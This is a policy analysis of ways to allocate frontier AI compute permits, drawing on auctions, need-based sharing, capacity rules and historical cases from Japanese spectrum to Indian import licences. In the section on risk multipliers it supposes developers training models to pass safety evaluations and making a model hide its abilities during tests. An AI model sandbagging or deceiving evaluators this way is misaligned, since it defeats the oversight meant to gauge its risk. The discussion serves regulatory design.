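| NTT Docomo | Over 90 per cent | 200 MHz |
| KDDI | Over 90 per cent | 200 MHz |
| SoftBank | 64 per cent | 100 MHz |
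| Rakuten | 56 per cent | 100 MHz |

(5G Observatory describes these figures as population coverage. New Breeze gives Docomo's 5G infrastructure deployment rate as 97.0 per cent, which may be a different measure.)

The operators that promised the most got twice as much of this spectrum as the others. They also planned to spend more. Docomo planned to invest at least 795 billion yen, about half of the four companies' planned total of 1.6 trillion (Tomás, 2019, *Japan approves carriers plans to build 5G networks*). Rakuten, a newcomer that hadn't yet launched its 4G service, expected to spend up to 200 billion.

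This is consistent with operators competing through their building plans, though established operators might have planned larger networks anyway. The figures show what the operators planned in 2019, not what they built. Japan wanted as much coverage as possible, so it had good reason to reward ambitious plans. But a government that caps compute and scores applicants on how many chips they plan to install would encourage them to build more than the cap lets them use.

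### Chips in return for American investment

The United States has rewarded investment in American data centres with chip exports, but apparently only in individual deals. Licences for Nvidia and Cerebras to supply chips to the United Arab Emirates reportedly required the country to invest a dollar in American AI infrastructure for every dollar it spent on its own. Tom's Hardware reported the same condition for Saudi Arabia. According to The Business Times' *US mulls new rules for AI chip exports, including requiring investments*, both countries had agreed to invest in the United States, and the Commerce Department said in March 2026 that it was discussing how to formalise its approach to them.

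According to The Indian Express' *US mulls new rules for AI chip exports, including requiring US investments*, the draft rule that the department withdrew that month would have extended the approach to the largest orders from other countries, though buyers might have been able to offer security guarantees instead of investing. For orders of up to 100,000 chips, a buyer would have needed assurances from its own government. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official, warned that the US government might use such broad licence requirements as leverage over allies rather than for security. The rule that did take effect in November 2026 has no known requirement to invest in the United States.

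The American data centre earns money, so the matching condition costs a buyer less than Tom's Hardware implies when it describes the condition as making chips twice as expensive. Suppose a buyer gets $1.3 billion of value from every $1 billion it spends at home. It will accept the condition as long as it loses less than $300 million on the matching $1 billion it spends in America, so it might build a data centre there worth only a little over $700 million. That would be overbuilding, because the buyer would build it only to get the licence. If the data centre is worth what it costs, as many probably were during the 2026 chip shortage, the buyer's main problem is raising twice as much money.

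This condition also gives a buyer no reason to invest more than a dollar for each dollar spent at home. If officials had a fixed number of chips and favoured the largest investors, buyers would have to outspend one another, as in the contest model.

### Permits weighted by risk

A merit test can also change how many permits a developer needs. In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (World Economic Forum, February 2026), Christoph proposes capping the compute used for high-stakes training runs. Developers would hold tradable permits, measured in units of compute. Independent evaluations would help set a risk multiplier, so a developer with stronger safeguards and a lower risk of misuse would need fewer permits for the same run. Christoph compares this with banking rules that tie capital requirements to risk.

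He doesn't suggest any figures. Suppose a permit for 10^26 FLOP costs $50 million, as in the earlier auction, and a developer plans a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

| Risk multiplier | Permits needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP | $80 million |
| 1.0 | 2 × 10^26 FLOP | $100 million |
| 1.5 | 3 × 10^26 FLOP | $150 million |

A developer with a multiplier of 1.5 would save $70 million by lowering it to 0.8, so it would pay up to that amount for better security and testing. The run needs the same chips either way, so owning more of them doesn't help.

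The reward for safety depends on the permit price. If the price halved, lowering the multiplier would save only $35 million, even though the run would be just as dangerous. If the government issued so many permits that they cost nothing, the multiplier would have no effect. Christoph notes that officials issued too many permits in the early years of Europe's carbon market, and the price crashed.

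Risk weights also make the total amount of training less predictable. If officials issued permits for 10^27 FLOP and every developer had a multiplier of 0.8, developers could use 1.25 × 10^27 FLOP. If every multiplier were 1.5, they could use only about 6.7 × 10^26 FLOP. Officials might want the total to vary this way, because developers would train less when they were more dangerous. Otherwise, officials could adjust the multipliers so that total use always came to 10^27 FLOP. But then one developer's improvement would raise its rivals' multipliers, and developers would have a reason to keep good safety methods secret.

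Counting permits in compute can also discourage safer methods that need more of it. The AI Futures Project wants rules under which companies would be willing to use algorithms that are ten times less efficient but safer. With such an algorithm, the run in the example would take 2 × 10^27 FLOP. Even with a multiplier of 0.8, the developer would need $800 million of permits at the same price, compared with $150 million for the ordinary method with a multiplier of 1.5. The safer method would need fewer permits than the ordinary one only if its multiplier fell below 0.15.

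### Who sets the multiplier, and how developers could game it

A developer may find it cheaper to game the safety tests than to make its model safer. Suppose the developer can earn the 0.8 multiplier by spending $60 million on real improvements, which leaves it $10 million better off. For $15 million, it could instead train its model to do well on the evaluators' usual tests, with a 50 per cent chance of fooling them. That would leave it $20 million better off on average, so it would choose to game the tests. If there is no penalty for trying, evaluators have to catch more than about 64 per cent of such attempts before real improvements become the more profitable choice.

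Evaluation is harder because a developer needs permits before training starts, when there is no new model to test. Evaluators could inspect the developer's security and earlier models, then adjust the multiplier after testing the finished model. But the developer might then make the model hide its abilities during tests. The developer also couldn't be sure how many chips it needed. With permits for 4 × 10^26 FLOP, it could train with 5 × 10^26 at a multiplier of 0.8 but only about 2.7 × 10^26 at 1.5. The difference would keep more than 18,000 chips busy for a year, and those chips might sit idle if the evaluation went badly.

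Christoph doesn't say who would turn the evaluations into a multiplier. The AI Futures Project suggests a way to assess risk for a different scheme, which would cap companies' risk. The government would require several outside assessors, each with the same access to a company's systems as an employee. Officials would average the assessors' estimates, using the same weights for every company. Averaging would limit what a developer could gain by influencing one assessor. If three equally weighted assessors each set a multiplier of 1.5 and one then lowered its figure to 0.8, the average would fall only to about 1.27.

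The group still expects companies to put pressure on assessors and thinks it would be hard to build an institution that could resist. It also points out that a risk report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, does not give the numerical risk estimates that the scheme would need. An assessment of risk over the next few months might not reward safety research that takes years to produce results.

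Officials could try to reward something easier to count, such as the amount of compute a developer uses for safety research. But safety research is often hard to distinguish from work that makes AI more capable, and much research is both. The AI Futures Project suggests that companies publish the results and code from any compute they count as safety research, with a few approved exceptions. A company that used this compute to make its AI more capable would then pay for all of the work but share the benefits with its competitors.

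Requiring companies to publish everything also has a drawback, because they might keep their best code and algorithms out of safety experiments, which would make the research less useful. The group therefore suggests starting with a small requirement, such as 5 per cent of a company's compute, and raising it to perhaps 25 per cent once the rules seem to be working.

### Official discretion and the 2026 model decisions

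Any test that relies on judgement lets officials favour some applicants over others. The US government made such choices in 2026, when it decided which organisations could use Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. It controlled access to finished models, not compute, and set no known limit on the number of users. Its decisions are evidence of how officials use discretion, but not of how a compute cap would affect model development.

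According to Techzine, a technology news site, the government imposed export restrictions on 13 June that required Anthropic to keep foreign users away from its models Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to identify foreign users, so it took both models offline everywhere. Later that month, the government allowed more than 100 selected American organisations, which Anthropic said manage or protect critical infrastructure, to use Mythos 5 again. They could also let foreign employees use it without an export licence, but the restrictions still applied to all other organisations. OpenAI postponed the general release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and offered it only to a limited group of vetted partners.

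The government said it wanted to prevent people from using the models for cyberattacks. Legal experts and advocacy groups complained that the selection criteria were unclear. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted the need for thorough safety tests but didn't think the government should choose who got access.

The export restrictions on Anthropic were short-lived, but the government's role in choosing users seems to have lasted longer. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that both companies needed government approval for the lists of partners allowed to use their restricted models. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed. In October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) noted that the administration still hadn't published its framework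 for AI models, so it was unclear which models the framework covered.

None of this proves favouritism. Organisations that protect power grids or banks are reasonable early users of a model with strong cybersecurity skills. But if the criteria are secret, a rejected organisation will struggle to show that officials treated it unfairly, and lobbying may seem a better use of its money than improving its security. Even the old American hearings for radio licences used stated criteria that a court could strike down.

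The AI Futures Project thinks uniform compute rules are harder to turn against a particular company than a limit on risk. For example, the government might require every frontier developer to use at least 70 per cent of its compute to serve outside customers. Officials couldn't tighten that rule only for a company they disliked. They might take a bribe to ignore a violation, but it would still appear in the company's records. Under a limit on risk, an assessor might put a company's risk at 2 per cent when 1 per cent would have been fair, and bias would be very hard to prove. The group still considers a well-run limit on risk better than a compute rule, because it would reward companies for slowing down only when doing so reduced risk.

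A uniform rule can still hurt some companies more than others. A developer with plenty of customers could easily meet the 70 per cent requirement, while one with few customers might have to leave chips idle. Officials could choose the percentage to harm a particular company, though they would have to do so openly and apply it to everyone else.

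## Allocating by stated need

Officials who don't want to rank applicants by merit could ask each developer how much compute it needs and divide the permits on that basis. Developers know their own plans better than officials do, but they gain from overstating their needs. Officials must also decide what counts as need, because the definition can either discourage or reward building.

### Lacking machines, or having idle ones

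Need can mean that an applicant has no machines of its own, as it often does in public computing programmes that help researchers who can't afford chips. Suppose a government lends permitted chips to developers that are short of them, and lends one chip fewer for every chip a developer buys. In the running example, a chip costs $30,000 and does $90,000 of work. A developer that buys one spends $30,000 and ends up with no more chips than before, so it doesn't buy. If officials withdrew only half a chip for each one bought, the developer would gain $45,000 of work for its $30,000, and buying would be worthwhile. Developers stop buying once officials withdraw more than two-thirds of a chip for each one bought.

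An applicant can also need permits because its chips would stand idle without them. Suppose each of the four developers in the earlier model has a chip for every permit it holds, and officials offer 100,000 extra permits, shared in proportion to each developer's idle chips. By the earlier formula, the developers would buy 225,000 more chips. After the permits were shared out, 125,000 of those chips would still be idle, at a cost of $3.75 billion.

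If an application form asks how much compute a developer "needs" without defining need, a university with no chips and a company with a warehouse full of them could both claim to be the neediest applicant.

### Why requests grow

Retailers inflated their orders when supplies were short as early as a century ago. *Supplier Capacity Decisions Under Retailer Competition and Delays* (Goncalves and Arango, 2010) quotes a 1924 account by Mitchell of manufacturers that could fill only 80 per cent of each order. The next season, retailers that wanted 90 units ordered 100 to be surer of getting 90.

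Suppose a government has 100 units of compute to allocate, and three developers need 20, 50 and 60. Their needs add up to 130, so at least one developer must get less than it needs. Officials could cut every request by the same percentage (proportional sharing) or by the same amount (linear sharing). Under either rule, the largest developer can get everything it needs by asking for more than it needs, which leaves less for the other two.

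| Rule | Shares if everyone is honest | Inflated request from the largest developer | Shares after that request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 15.4, 38.5, 46.2 | 105 | 11.4, 28.6, 60 |
| Linear | 10, 40, 50 | 75 | 5, 35, 60 |

The other two developers will then raise their own requests. Under proportional sharing, requests keep rising unless officials cap them or penalize large ones, because at least one developer always gets less than it wants and can gain by asking for more. Lariviere and Cachon (1999), in *An Equilibrium Analysis of Linear, Proportional and Uniform Allocation of Scarce Capacity*, find that in such cases a retailer can justify an order of any size above what it wants.

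Inflated requests also mislead whoever sets the cap. If the three developers ask for 300 units in total, a cap of 100 looks like a third of what they need, when it is really about three-quarters. *Capacity Choice and Allocation* (Lariviere and Cachon, 1999), a related paper on suppliers and retailers, shows that a supplier may build more capacity under a rule that retailers can manipulate than under one that makes them order honestly. That capacity will still look too small compared with the orders. Officials setting next year's cap would likewise face complaints from developers that capacity is too small.

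### The uniform rule

Lariviere and Cachon also study the uniform rule, which removes the reason to exaggerate. Officials start by dividing the supply equally. Anyone who asked for less than an equal share gets what they asked for, and officials divide the rest equally among the remaining applicants. They repeat this until nobody would get more than their request.

In the example, an equal share is 33.3 units. The developer that needs 20 gets 20, which leaves 80 for the other two. Both need more than 40, so they get 40 each.

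The developer that needs 60 still gets 40 if it asks for 105, and gets less if it asks for less than 40. The developer that needs 20 could get up to 33.3 by exaggerating, but it has no use for the extra units and may have to pay for them. Lariviere and Cachon prove that the uniform rule always has a single equilibrium, in which every retailer orders the amount it wants.

The rule depends on each applicant wanting only a limited amount. *Testing the simplicity of strategy-proof mechanisms* (2024) gives the example of two teaching assistants who divide twenty hours of tutoring between them and spend the rest of their working time grading. Each has a preferred number of tutoring hours and is worse off with more or fewer. If developers may resell permits, they no longer have such a limit, so the developer that needs 20 units would ask for at least 33.3 and sell the surplus.

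Developers can also get more by posing as several applicants. Suppose the largest developer applies through two subsidiaries that ask for 30 units each, so the requests are now 20, 50, 30 and 30. The smallest developer still gets 20, and the other three applicants get 26.7 each. The largest developer gets 53.3 units in total instead of 40, while the developer that asked for 50 drops from 40 to 26.7. To prevent this, officials would have to find out who owns each applicant, as they would under a weakened capacity rule.

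The uniform rule also does not account for how much applicants gain from each unit. If a unit were worth $3 million to the largest developer and $1 million to the others, moving 20 units from them to it would add $40 million. Lariviere and Cachon show that no rule of this kind can both make retailers order honestly and maximise their total profit. An auction can make better use of such differences because bidders must pay for what they claim to want.

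### Asking for more to hurt a rival

Even without resale or subsidiaries, developers may exaggerate their needs if they compete for the same customers. *Equilibrium Analysis of Capacity Allocation with Demand Competition* (Liu, 2012) studies two retailers that share a supplier. Each sale by either retailer lowers the price both can charge, and the uniform rule doesn't always lead them to order honestly.

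Suppose that permits and chips are free, and that developer A can charge a price of 10 minus the total compute it and developer B sell, while B can charge 8 minus that total. If permits were unlimited, A would sell 4 units and B would sell 2. Now suppose the government issues 6.5 units, slightly more than the 6 they want. If B asks for 3.25 or more, each developer gets half the supply, or 3.25 units. B's profit rises from 4 to about 4.9, while A's falls from 16 to about 11.4. B gains partly because A has less to sell.

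Liu assumes that retailers sell everything they receive. If B could leave some permits unused, it would sell only about 2.4 of its 3.25 units, make a profit of about 5.6, and hoard the remaining permits, even under a rule that is supposed to make requests honest.

Liu also finds that a supplier can sometimes sell more by having less capacity. In this example, if the government issued 7 units instead of 6.5, B would have to take so many units to restrict A that it would push the price down too far. B would ask for only 2, and the two developers would use 6 units in total. When developers must use all their permits, lowering the cap from 7 units to 6.5 would therefore increase their compute use. This happens only in a narrow range, but officials can't assume that a smaller cap always reduces computing.

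### What people do in laboratory experiments

*Learning and Calibrating Heterogeneous Bounded Rational Market Behaviour with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an experiment in which 30 university students played retailers for 30 rounds, in randomly chosen pairs. Each student needed 50 units and could ask for up to 100, but the supplier had only 90 units per pair and shared them in proportion to requests. Theory predicts that both students will ask for 100, which would get them 45 each, the same as if both had asked for the 50 they needed.

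The most common requests were between 60 and 80. Students exaggerated, but much less than the theory predicts. They also exaggerated less than would have been best given each other's moderation, because a student facing a request for 70 had to ask for about 88 to get the full 50 units. *Modeling Bounded Rationality in Capacity Allocation Games with the Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Chen, Su and Zhao, 2012), which may be the original study of this experiment, explains such behaviour with a model in which people make mistakes and aren't sure what their opponents will do. Its subjects became more rational with practice, so a company's permit staff might exaggerate more in the fifth year of a scheme than in the first.

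*Cognitive hierarchy in capacity allocation games* (2018) predicts that retailers will order more when there are fewer of them or less capacity to share, and its experiment supports both predictions. This is a concern for frontier AI, where a handful of developers would compete for a tight cap. The paper also finds that moderately strategic retailers earn more than naive retailers or the most sophisticated ones.

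Spiliotopoulou, Donohue and Gürbüz (2021), in *Ordering Behavior and the Impact of Allocation Mechanisms*, compared proportional, linear and uniform sharing. They were interested in a European dairy company that shares its stock among retailers in proportion to their orders. In laboratory experiments in Amsterdam and Tilburg, participants playing retailers faced both shortages and surpluses. According to Gürbüz, participants ordered their true demand 45 per cent of the time under the uniform rule and less than 10 per cent of the time under the other two. They exaggerated most under linear sharing.

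Even when honesty was their best strategy, people were dishonest more than half the time. They often reacted to the latest gap between what they had ordered and received. Misreporting grew over time and reduced the retailers' own profits. An official who adopts the uniform rule would therefore have to explain it well, and might show applicants in advance that a bigger request wouldn't get them more.

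The researchers also tested a "tailored uniform" rule, which allows larger differences between retailers' shares without giving them a reason to misreport. People adjusted their orders about as much as under the ordinary uniform rule, but the stock went to better use when retailers' demand differed. Officials may want a similar rule if one developer plans frontier training and another trains small models for hospitals.

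Goncalves and Arango studied the supplier's side by having 80 engineering students in Colombia run a factory for 40 simulated weeks. They excluded five extreme cases from the analysis. Customer demand rose permanently from 100 to 120 units a week. Computer-controlled retailers reacted to late deliveries by inflating their orders, either mildly or strongly, and new capacity took either one week or three to arrive. The students knew about the inflation but still built too much. With mild inflation, they ended up with 1.7 times the best level of capacity. With strong inflation, the ratio was 2.8 when capacity took one week to arrive and 4.4 when it took three.

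Some of the early building was sensible, because more capacity could shorten the delays that made retailers inflate their orders. But the students built too much for too long and cut too little afterwards. A chipmaker that treated developers' permit requests as a sales forecast could make the same mistake, as chip manufacturers did when customers placed double orders after the pandemic.

### Buying permits to seem needy

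Developers may exaggerate their need through what they buy as well as what they claim, even though buying costs money. Harstad and Eskeland (2010), in *Trading for the Future*, argue that a government that judges need by purchases can distort the permit market. They consider tradable pollution permits that the government later redistributes towards firms for which cutting pollution is expensive. Firms expect this, so they buy too many permits now to look as if their costs are high.

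A developer could do the same with compute permits. Suppose a lot trades for $50 million, and a developer would earn only $40 million by using one more. Buying it would lose the developer $10 million. But if officials treat the purchase as a sign of need and give the developer an extra half-lot next year, worth $25 million, it gains $15 million overall. A developer with a spare lot also has a reason not to sell, because officials would take the sale as a sign that it could manage with less.

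If every developer buys extra permits to look needy, they bid the price above what permits are worth in use. For example, if another lot is worth $50 million to each of them this year and brings free permits worth $25 million next year, they will bid up to $75 million for it. Officials have only a fixed number of free permits, so developers can't all gain. Permits also go to the developers who most want to look needy, and they may not have the best use for them.

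*Trading for the Future* concludes that a ban on trading can work better under three conditions. Similarity between firms favours a ban because trade then achieves little. If a lot is worth $52 million to one developer and $50 million to another, moving it creates only $2 million of value. A high permit price also favours a ban, because it makes future free permits more valuable and so gives firms more reason to appear needy. Frequent redistribution does too, because it gives firms more occasions to try to appear needy.

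A frontier compute scheme could meet all three conditions, particularly if officials revised shares every year to keep up with better algorithms. But the result is theoretical and concerns pollution, and a ban on trading would be costly if developers' plans differed greatly. Officials could instead allow trading and promise to ignore purchases when they set future shares. This would work only if developers believed the promise, and they may not if a company that has run short is lobbying for help.

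### American metals in the Second World War

The United States tried several ways of rationing industrial metals during World War II. At first, officials attached priority ratings to orders, and suppliers filled the highest-rated orders first. A rating gave an order a place in the queue but didn't reserve any metal for it. Officials gave so many orders the top rating, A-1-a, that it no longer helped much. In mid-1942 they added four higher grades, AA-1 to AA-4, and an AAA grade for emergencies.

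The War Production Board, the agency in charge of wartime industry, also tried asking manufacturers how much metal they needed. Under its Production Requirements Plan, companies reported their stocks and their needs for the next quarter. But the board's staff had to judge claims from thousands of companies without knowing exactly which military programmes each one served.

The Controlled Materials Plan, announced in November 1942 and fully in force by July 1943, covered steel, copper and aluminium. The War Production Board estimated the supply for each quarter and divided it among "claimant agencies" such as the Army, the Navy and the Maritime Commission. Each agency divided its allotment among its programmes and gave its main contractors rights to obtain metal, and the contractors passed some of these rights to subcontractors. Claims were based on bills of materials, which list the metal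 needed for each product.

An agency with a fixed allotment had a reason to question its contractors' claims, because metal wasted on one ship was not available for another. The agencies could still exaggerate their own needs to the board, but there were far fewer agency claims to check than contractor claims. The plan was not the only reason for the easier conditions of 1943, since metal supplies were growing and the government had cut back its most ambitious production targets.

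Compute officials could ask developers for the planned size of the model and the amount of training data, then estimate how much compute the training run needs. A common rule of thumb for language models multiplies the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data, then by six. A model with 10^12 parameters, trained on 10^13 tokens, would need about 6 × 10^25 FLOP. If the developer asked for three times as much, officials could ask why. But this would only check whether the request matched the plan. A developer could still justify a larger request by planning a larger model than it needed.

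### The Texas grid queue

Data-centre developers already inflate requests for electricity. In August 2026, ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, had requests from large electricity users for about 474 GW, mostly for data centres. That is more than five times the grid's peak demand in August 2023, which was about 85.5 GW. Developers can't have expected to build everything in the queue. A request can cost little compared with the value of an early connection, so a company that wants one data centre may apply at several sites and build at whichever gets power first.

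ERCOT and local utilities study whether the grid can serve each project, rather than sharing out electricity in proportion to requests. Speculative requests still take up engineers' time and make it hard to tell which power lines Texas needs.

Texas Senate Bill 6, a June 2025 law, is meant to reduce the number of requests for grid connections of 75 MW or more. Applicants must pay at least $100,000 for an initial study, show that they control the site, and disclose similar requests elsewhere in the state that could lead them to change or withdraw this one. They must also prove financial commitment, for example with a security deposit.

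These measures discourage different kinds of exaggeration. A $100,000 fee may put off someone with no financing, but it adds only $100 per megawatt to a 1,000 MW request. If the fee doesn't rise with size, a developer that needs 500 MW also has no reason to request only that much. A hypothetical deposit of $50,000 per megawatt would put an extra $25 million at risk if that developer requested 1,000 MW. Requiring proof of a site makes duplicate applications more expensive, although a developer could lease several sites. The disclosure rule covers only Texas, so officials might not learn that the same company has applied in Ohio.

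The queue roughly doubled after the law passed, reaching about 226 GW in late 2025. This doesn't show that the law failed, because the state needed time to implement its details, demand for AI computing was growing quickly, and the queue might have grown even faster without the law.

In its forecasts, ERCOT has also counted many planned data centres at about half their requested size, because it found that existing ones used only about half the power they had asked for. That makes sense for a forecast, but if officials used the same discount to allocate permits, developers would soon learn to double their requests.

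### China's approvals of Nvidia purchases

China has used a need test to limit purchases of foreign chips. In September 2025, regulators reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying an Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. After President Trump agreed that December to allow sales of the more powerful H200, the Financial Times reported that Chinese buyers would probably have to explain why domestic chips couldn't meet their needs.

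In late January 2026, Reuters reported that Beijing had allowed ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to buy more than 400,000 H200s in total, while other companies waited. China published no formula for these decisions, so outsiders can't tell how much the explanations mattered. The approvals didn't guarantee delivery, and H200 shipments stalled.

A test like this defines need as the lack of a good domestic alternative, which could discourage companies from developing one. Suppose a company spends $50 million adapting its software to Chinese chips. If it succeeds, it weakens its case for importing Nvidia chips. A company that makes little effort can truthfully say the domestic chips don't work for it. Beijing wants its chip industry to grow, so it would have to check whether applicants had really tried to use Chinese chips.

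Reuters also reported in December 2025 that officials had discussed making companies buy a certain number of domestic chips with each H200. That would give companies a reason to buy Chinese chips, but not necessarily to use them. Suppose an H200 is worth $20,000 more to a company than it costs, and the company must also buy a $15,000 domestic chip that it doesn't want. The company would still gain $5,000 by buying both, even if it never used the domestic chip.

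## Allocating by capacity, output or past use

Officials who don't trust developers' stated needs can allocate by what developers own, produce or have already used. These figures are harder to fake than a statement of need. But developers can also raise them without lying, by buying more chips or doing more computing before officials measure. Whether this benefits them depends mostly on the date of the measurement.

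### Fixed and updated shares

A fixed share depends on what a developer had or did in the past. Suppose officials announce in March that they will divide permits according to the chips each developer owned the previous December. A developer that owned a quarter of the chips gets a quarter of the permits every year. Buying another chip in April doesn't change its share, so the developer buys one only if the work the chip does is worth the price. In carbon markets this method is called grandfathering.

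With updating, officials recalculate the shares from recent figures, perhaps every December. The chip from April then brings its owner more permits the next year and leaves rivals with fewer. This repeats the contest in the earlier model and rewards new chips every year that officials recalculate. If they measure output or use instead of chips, each operation performed this year helps earn next year's permits.

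Averaging over several years hardly weakens the reward. If officials use a two-year average, 100 extra chips in one year add 50 to the average in each of the next two calculations. The developer still gets the full reward, only later. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, getting half the reward after one year and half after two is worth about 87 per cent of getting it all today.

The drawback of fixed shares is that they go out of date. A company founded after the baseline date has no record, so it gets nothing. *Mandatory Oil Import Quota Program*, a law-journal article, describes this problem in an early American scheme for limiting oil imports. The scheme divided quotas among classes of importers on a largely historical basis, and had to create a class for "newcomers", firms that had never imported oil.

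Such exceptions bring back some of the effects of updating. Giving free permits to every new data centre subsidises construction, and a developer that would lose permits by closing an outdated data centre may keep it running.

### Building before an expected date

If each developer's share is fixed by the chips it holds on a set date, buying more chips stops increasing that share only after the date has passed. Developers who know the date in advance compete beforehand for shares that will last for years.

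The earlier model of four developers illustrates how much this matters. As before, the cap is 1 million chips, and a $30,000 chip does $90,000 of work with a permit. Assume that the shares last for two generations of chips, and ignore interest. A developer that wins a permit gets $90,000 of work from a chip it already owns, then makes a $60,000 profit on the chip that replaces it. The permit is therefore worth $150,000 at the time of the count, and the contest formula predicts 3.75 million chips.

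| How officials set shares | First generation of chips | Second generation | Idle chips in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalculate for each generation | 2.25 million | 2.25 million | 2.5 million |
| Announce a single date in advance | 3.75 million | 1 million | 2.75 million |
| Use a past date that nobody expected | 1 million | 1 million | None |

Announcing a single date in advance is slightly worse here than updating. (The last row assumes that the developers owned exactly 1 million chips on the surprise date.)

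It would be hard to surprise developers with a cap, because legislatures debate bills in public and developers read policy proposals. Even a small chance of a cap could lead developers to buy extra chips. Suppose an extra chip would lose a developer $5,000 in ordinary use but bring it $60,000 of free permits if a cap came and officials counted the chip. The developer would expect to gain from buying the chip if it thought the chance of both was better than one in twelve.

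Officials could choose a date from before anyone was discussing a cap. But because the industry is growing fast, the shares would then reflect one very different from today's. If training compute has kept growing four- to fivefold a year, as it did until 2024, the largest runs two years ago used roughly a twentieth as much compute as today's largest.

### Import licences tied to factory capacity

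Between 1956 and 1966, India rationed almost all of its imports, including raw materials and parts for its factories. Bhagwati and Srinivasan (1975), in *Import Control Policy*, found that officials had no workable way to rank industries by importance. Officials instead chose allocations that seemed fair, usually in proportion to installed capacity, employment or past imports. Firms could not legally resell the licences or the goods.

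*The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society* (Krueger, 1974) explains that when import licences are allocated by capacity, a factory owner whose machines stand idle for lack of materials can get more materials by installing more machines. The investment is worthwhile if the expected licences return at least as much as other investments would, even if the total number of licences never changes. Krueger also predicts that the more efficient firms in an industry will have more idle capacity, because they earn more from each licence.

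Indian import licences were valuable enough to compete for. A government committee valued them at one to five times their face value. Krueger's rough estimate assumed they were worth only three-quarters of the value of imports, which still came to about 5 per cent of national income in 1964. She didn't measure how much extra capacity firms built.

Bhagwati, Srinivasan and Panchamuki (1975), in *Static Allocational and Efficiency Impact on Growth*, report estimates of unused capacity made by India's National Council of Applied Economic Research. The averages for 1961 to 1964 depend heavily on how many shifts one thinks a factory should work.

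| Industry | Unused at the shifts factories actually worked | Unused at the shifts the council thought desirable |
|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | 26% | 56% |
| Metal products | 20% | 55% |
| Transport equipment | 17% | 42% |
| Food products | 13% | 15% |
| Textiles | 7% | 8% |

Chemicals and engineering relied heavily on imported materials, so the pattern fits the theory. However, strikes, power cuts and transport problems also kept factories idle. Many firms also needed a government licence to build, which kept competitors out and prices high, so a licensed firm could make a large profit from a half-idle factory. Bhagwati and colleagues thought licensing mattered even more in practice than the cheap materials that new capacity brought. They concluded that nobody could reliably calculate the lost production.

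The capacity figures were inaccurate because licences depended on them. Firms exaggerated their capacity, and officials refused to recognise real expansions because that would have obliged them to issue more licences.

Bhagwati (1978), in *Allocative Efficiency*, reports a statistical study of Pakistan, which, like India, gave factories shares of scarce imports. Industries that depended more on imported materials used less of their capacity, by about 2.7 percentage points for each 10-point increase in the imported share, after allowing for exports and some other differences. Chile's import rules gave firms little reason to add capacity, and a more thorough study there found no general link between import controls and idle factories. Firms in Colombia seem to have had some of the same incentive as firms in India, yet the effect looked weak. These countries differed in many other ways, so the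 comparison lends the theory only modest support.

Pakistan's government could have refused permission for new factories while existing ones stood idle. According to Bhagwati, it approved them partly to increase competition and spread ownership more widely. Officials also feared losing foreign aid that paid for new projects but not for raw materials. A separate limit on building factories doesn't help much if officials have their own reasons to approve more.

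These import licences are the closest historical case to a capacity rule for compute, since a chip without a permit is like a machine without materials. Chips are much easier to count than a factory's capacity is to measure, which should reduce false claims. But if the count were accurate, developers could raise their share only by buying more chips.

### American oil refineries

In the early 1970s, price controls made American crude oil cheaper than imported crude, and some refiners had better access to the cheap oil than others. The entitlements programme, which began in November 1974, made refiners with plenty of cheap oil pay those that relied on foreign oil. Congress later authorised an extra benefit for small refiners, which, according to GAO, covered those with a total capacity of up to 175,000 barrels a day.

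Chapel (1976), in *The Oil Entitlements Program and Its Effects on the Domestic Refining Industry*, argues that the payments made each extra barrel look cheaper to an individual refiner. Chapel's statistical tests supported the prediction that refiners would process more oil, use more foreign crude, and that imports of finished fuels would fall. But if the whole industry responded this way, every refiner's total costs would rise and each would produce more than was most profitable, much as the four developers in the contest model build too many chips.

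Refiners also built more plants. Oil & Gas Journal's *Phantom refining capacity* links the programme to "a mass of new distillation capacity". President Reagan ended the price controls and the payments in 1981, and many refineries then closed. Crow, in the same journal, cites an industry estimate that 4.3 million barrels a day of processing capacity closed after 1981 "for various reasons".

GAO gives some of those reasons. American refining capacity grew by 66 per cent between 1970 and 1981, but petroleum consumption unexpectedly fell by about 16 per cent between 1979 and the mid-1980s. The end of the programme also removed support that had kept many small refiners in business. These effects are hard to separate, and some of the new capacity could date from before the programme began. *Impact on Small Refiners of the Decision To Decontrol Crude Oil Prices* examined seven small refiners soon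 after decontrol. All seven expected to stay in business, and none wanted the small-refiner benefit back.

The refineries are more useful as a warning about size limits than as a measure of overbuilding. A compute scheme that gave small developers extra permits per chip would encourage people to set up small developers and existing ones to stay below the limit. Those businesses might fail once the government withdrew the extra permits. Their chips would probably still be used if other companies wanted them for inference, whereas a refinery can do little except refine oil.

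### Free allowances for European power and cement plants

Under the European Union's Emissions Trading System, power plants and factories must hand in an allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. Power companies could get free allowances for new plants only if they built them. This rewarded new construction, unlike the predetermined number of free allowances given to existing plants.

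Branger, Ponssard and colleagues (2015), in *EU ETS, Free Allocations and Activity Level Thresholds*, cite several researchers who argued that this distorted investment by acting as a subsidy, including Ellerman, and Pahle, Fan and Schill, who studied German coal plants. Such a rule could favour coal. Suppose officials give new plants free allowances for all their expected emissions, and an allowance for one tonne costs 20 euros. A coal plant that emits 5 million tonnes a year gets allowances worth 100 million euros, while a gas plant that emits 2 million tonnes gets 40 million euros' worth. Without free allowances, the carbon price would cost the coal plant 60 million euros a year more than the gas plant. The free allowances remove that difference.

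This argument about incentives doesn't show how many coal plants the rule caused, but it applies fairly directly to compute. If officials reserved free permits for new data centres and gave each centre enough for all its chips, they would subsidise large data centres and give a developer with an inefficient training method more permits than one with an efficient method.

The cement industry provides much better measurements. From 2013, European cement plants received free emissions allowances based on their past output, but a plant lost some of them if its output had fallen too far the year before.

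| Previous year's output, compared with the historical level | Part of the full free allocation |
|---|---|
| At least 50% | 100% |
| 25% to just under 50% | 50% |
| 10% to just under 25% | 25% |
| Under 10% | None |

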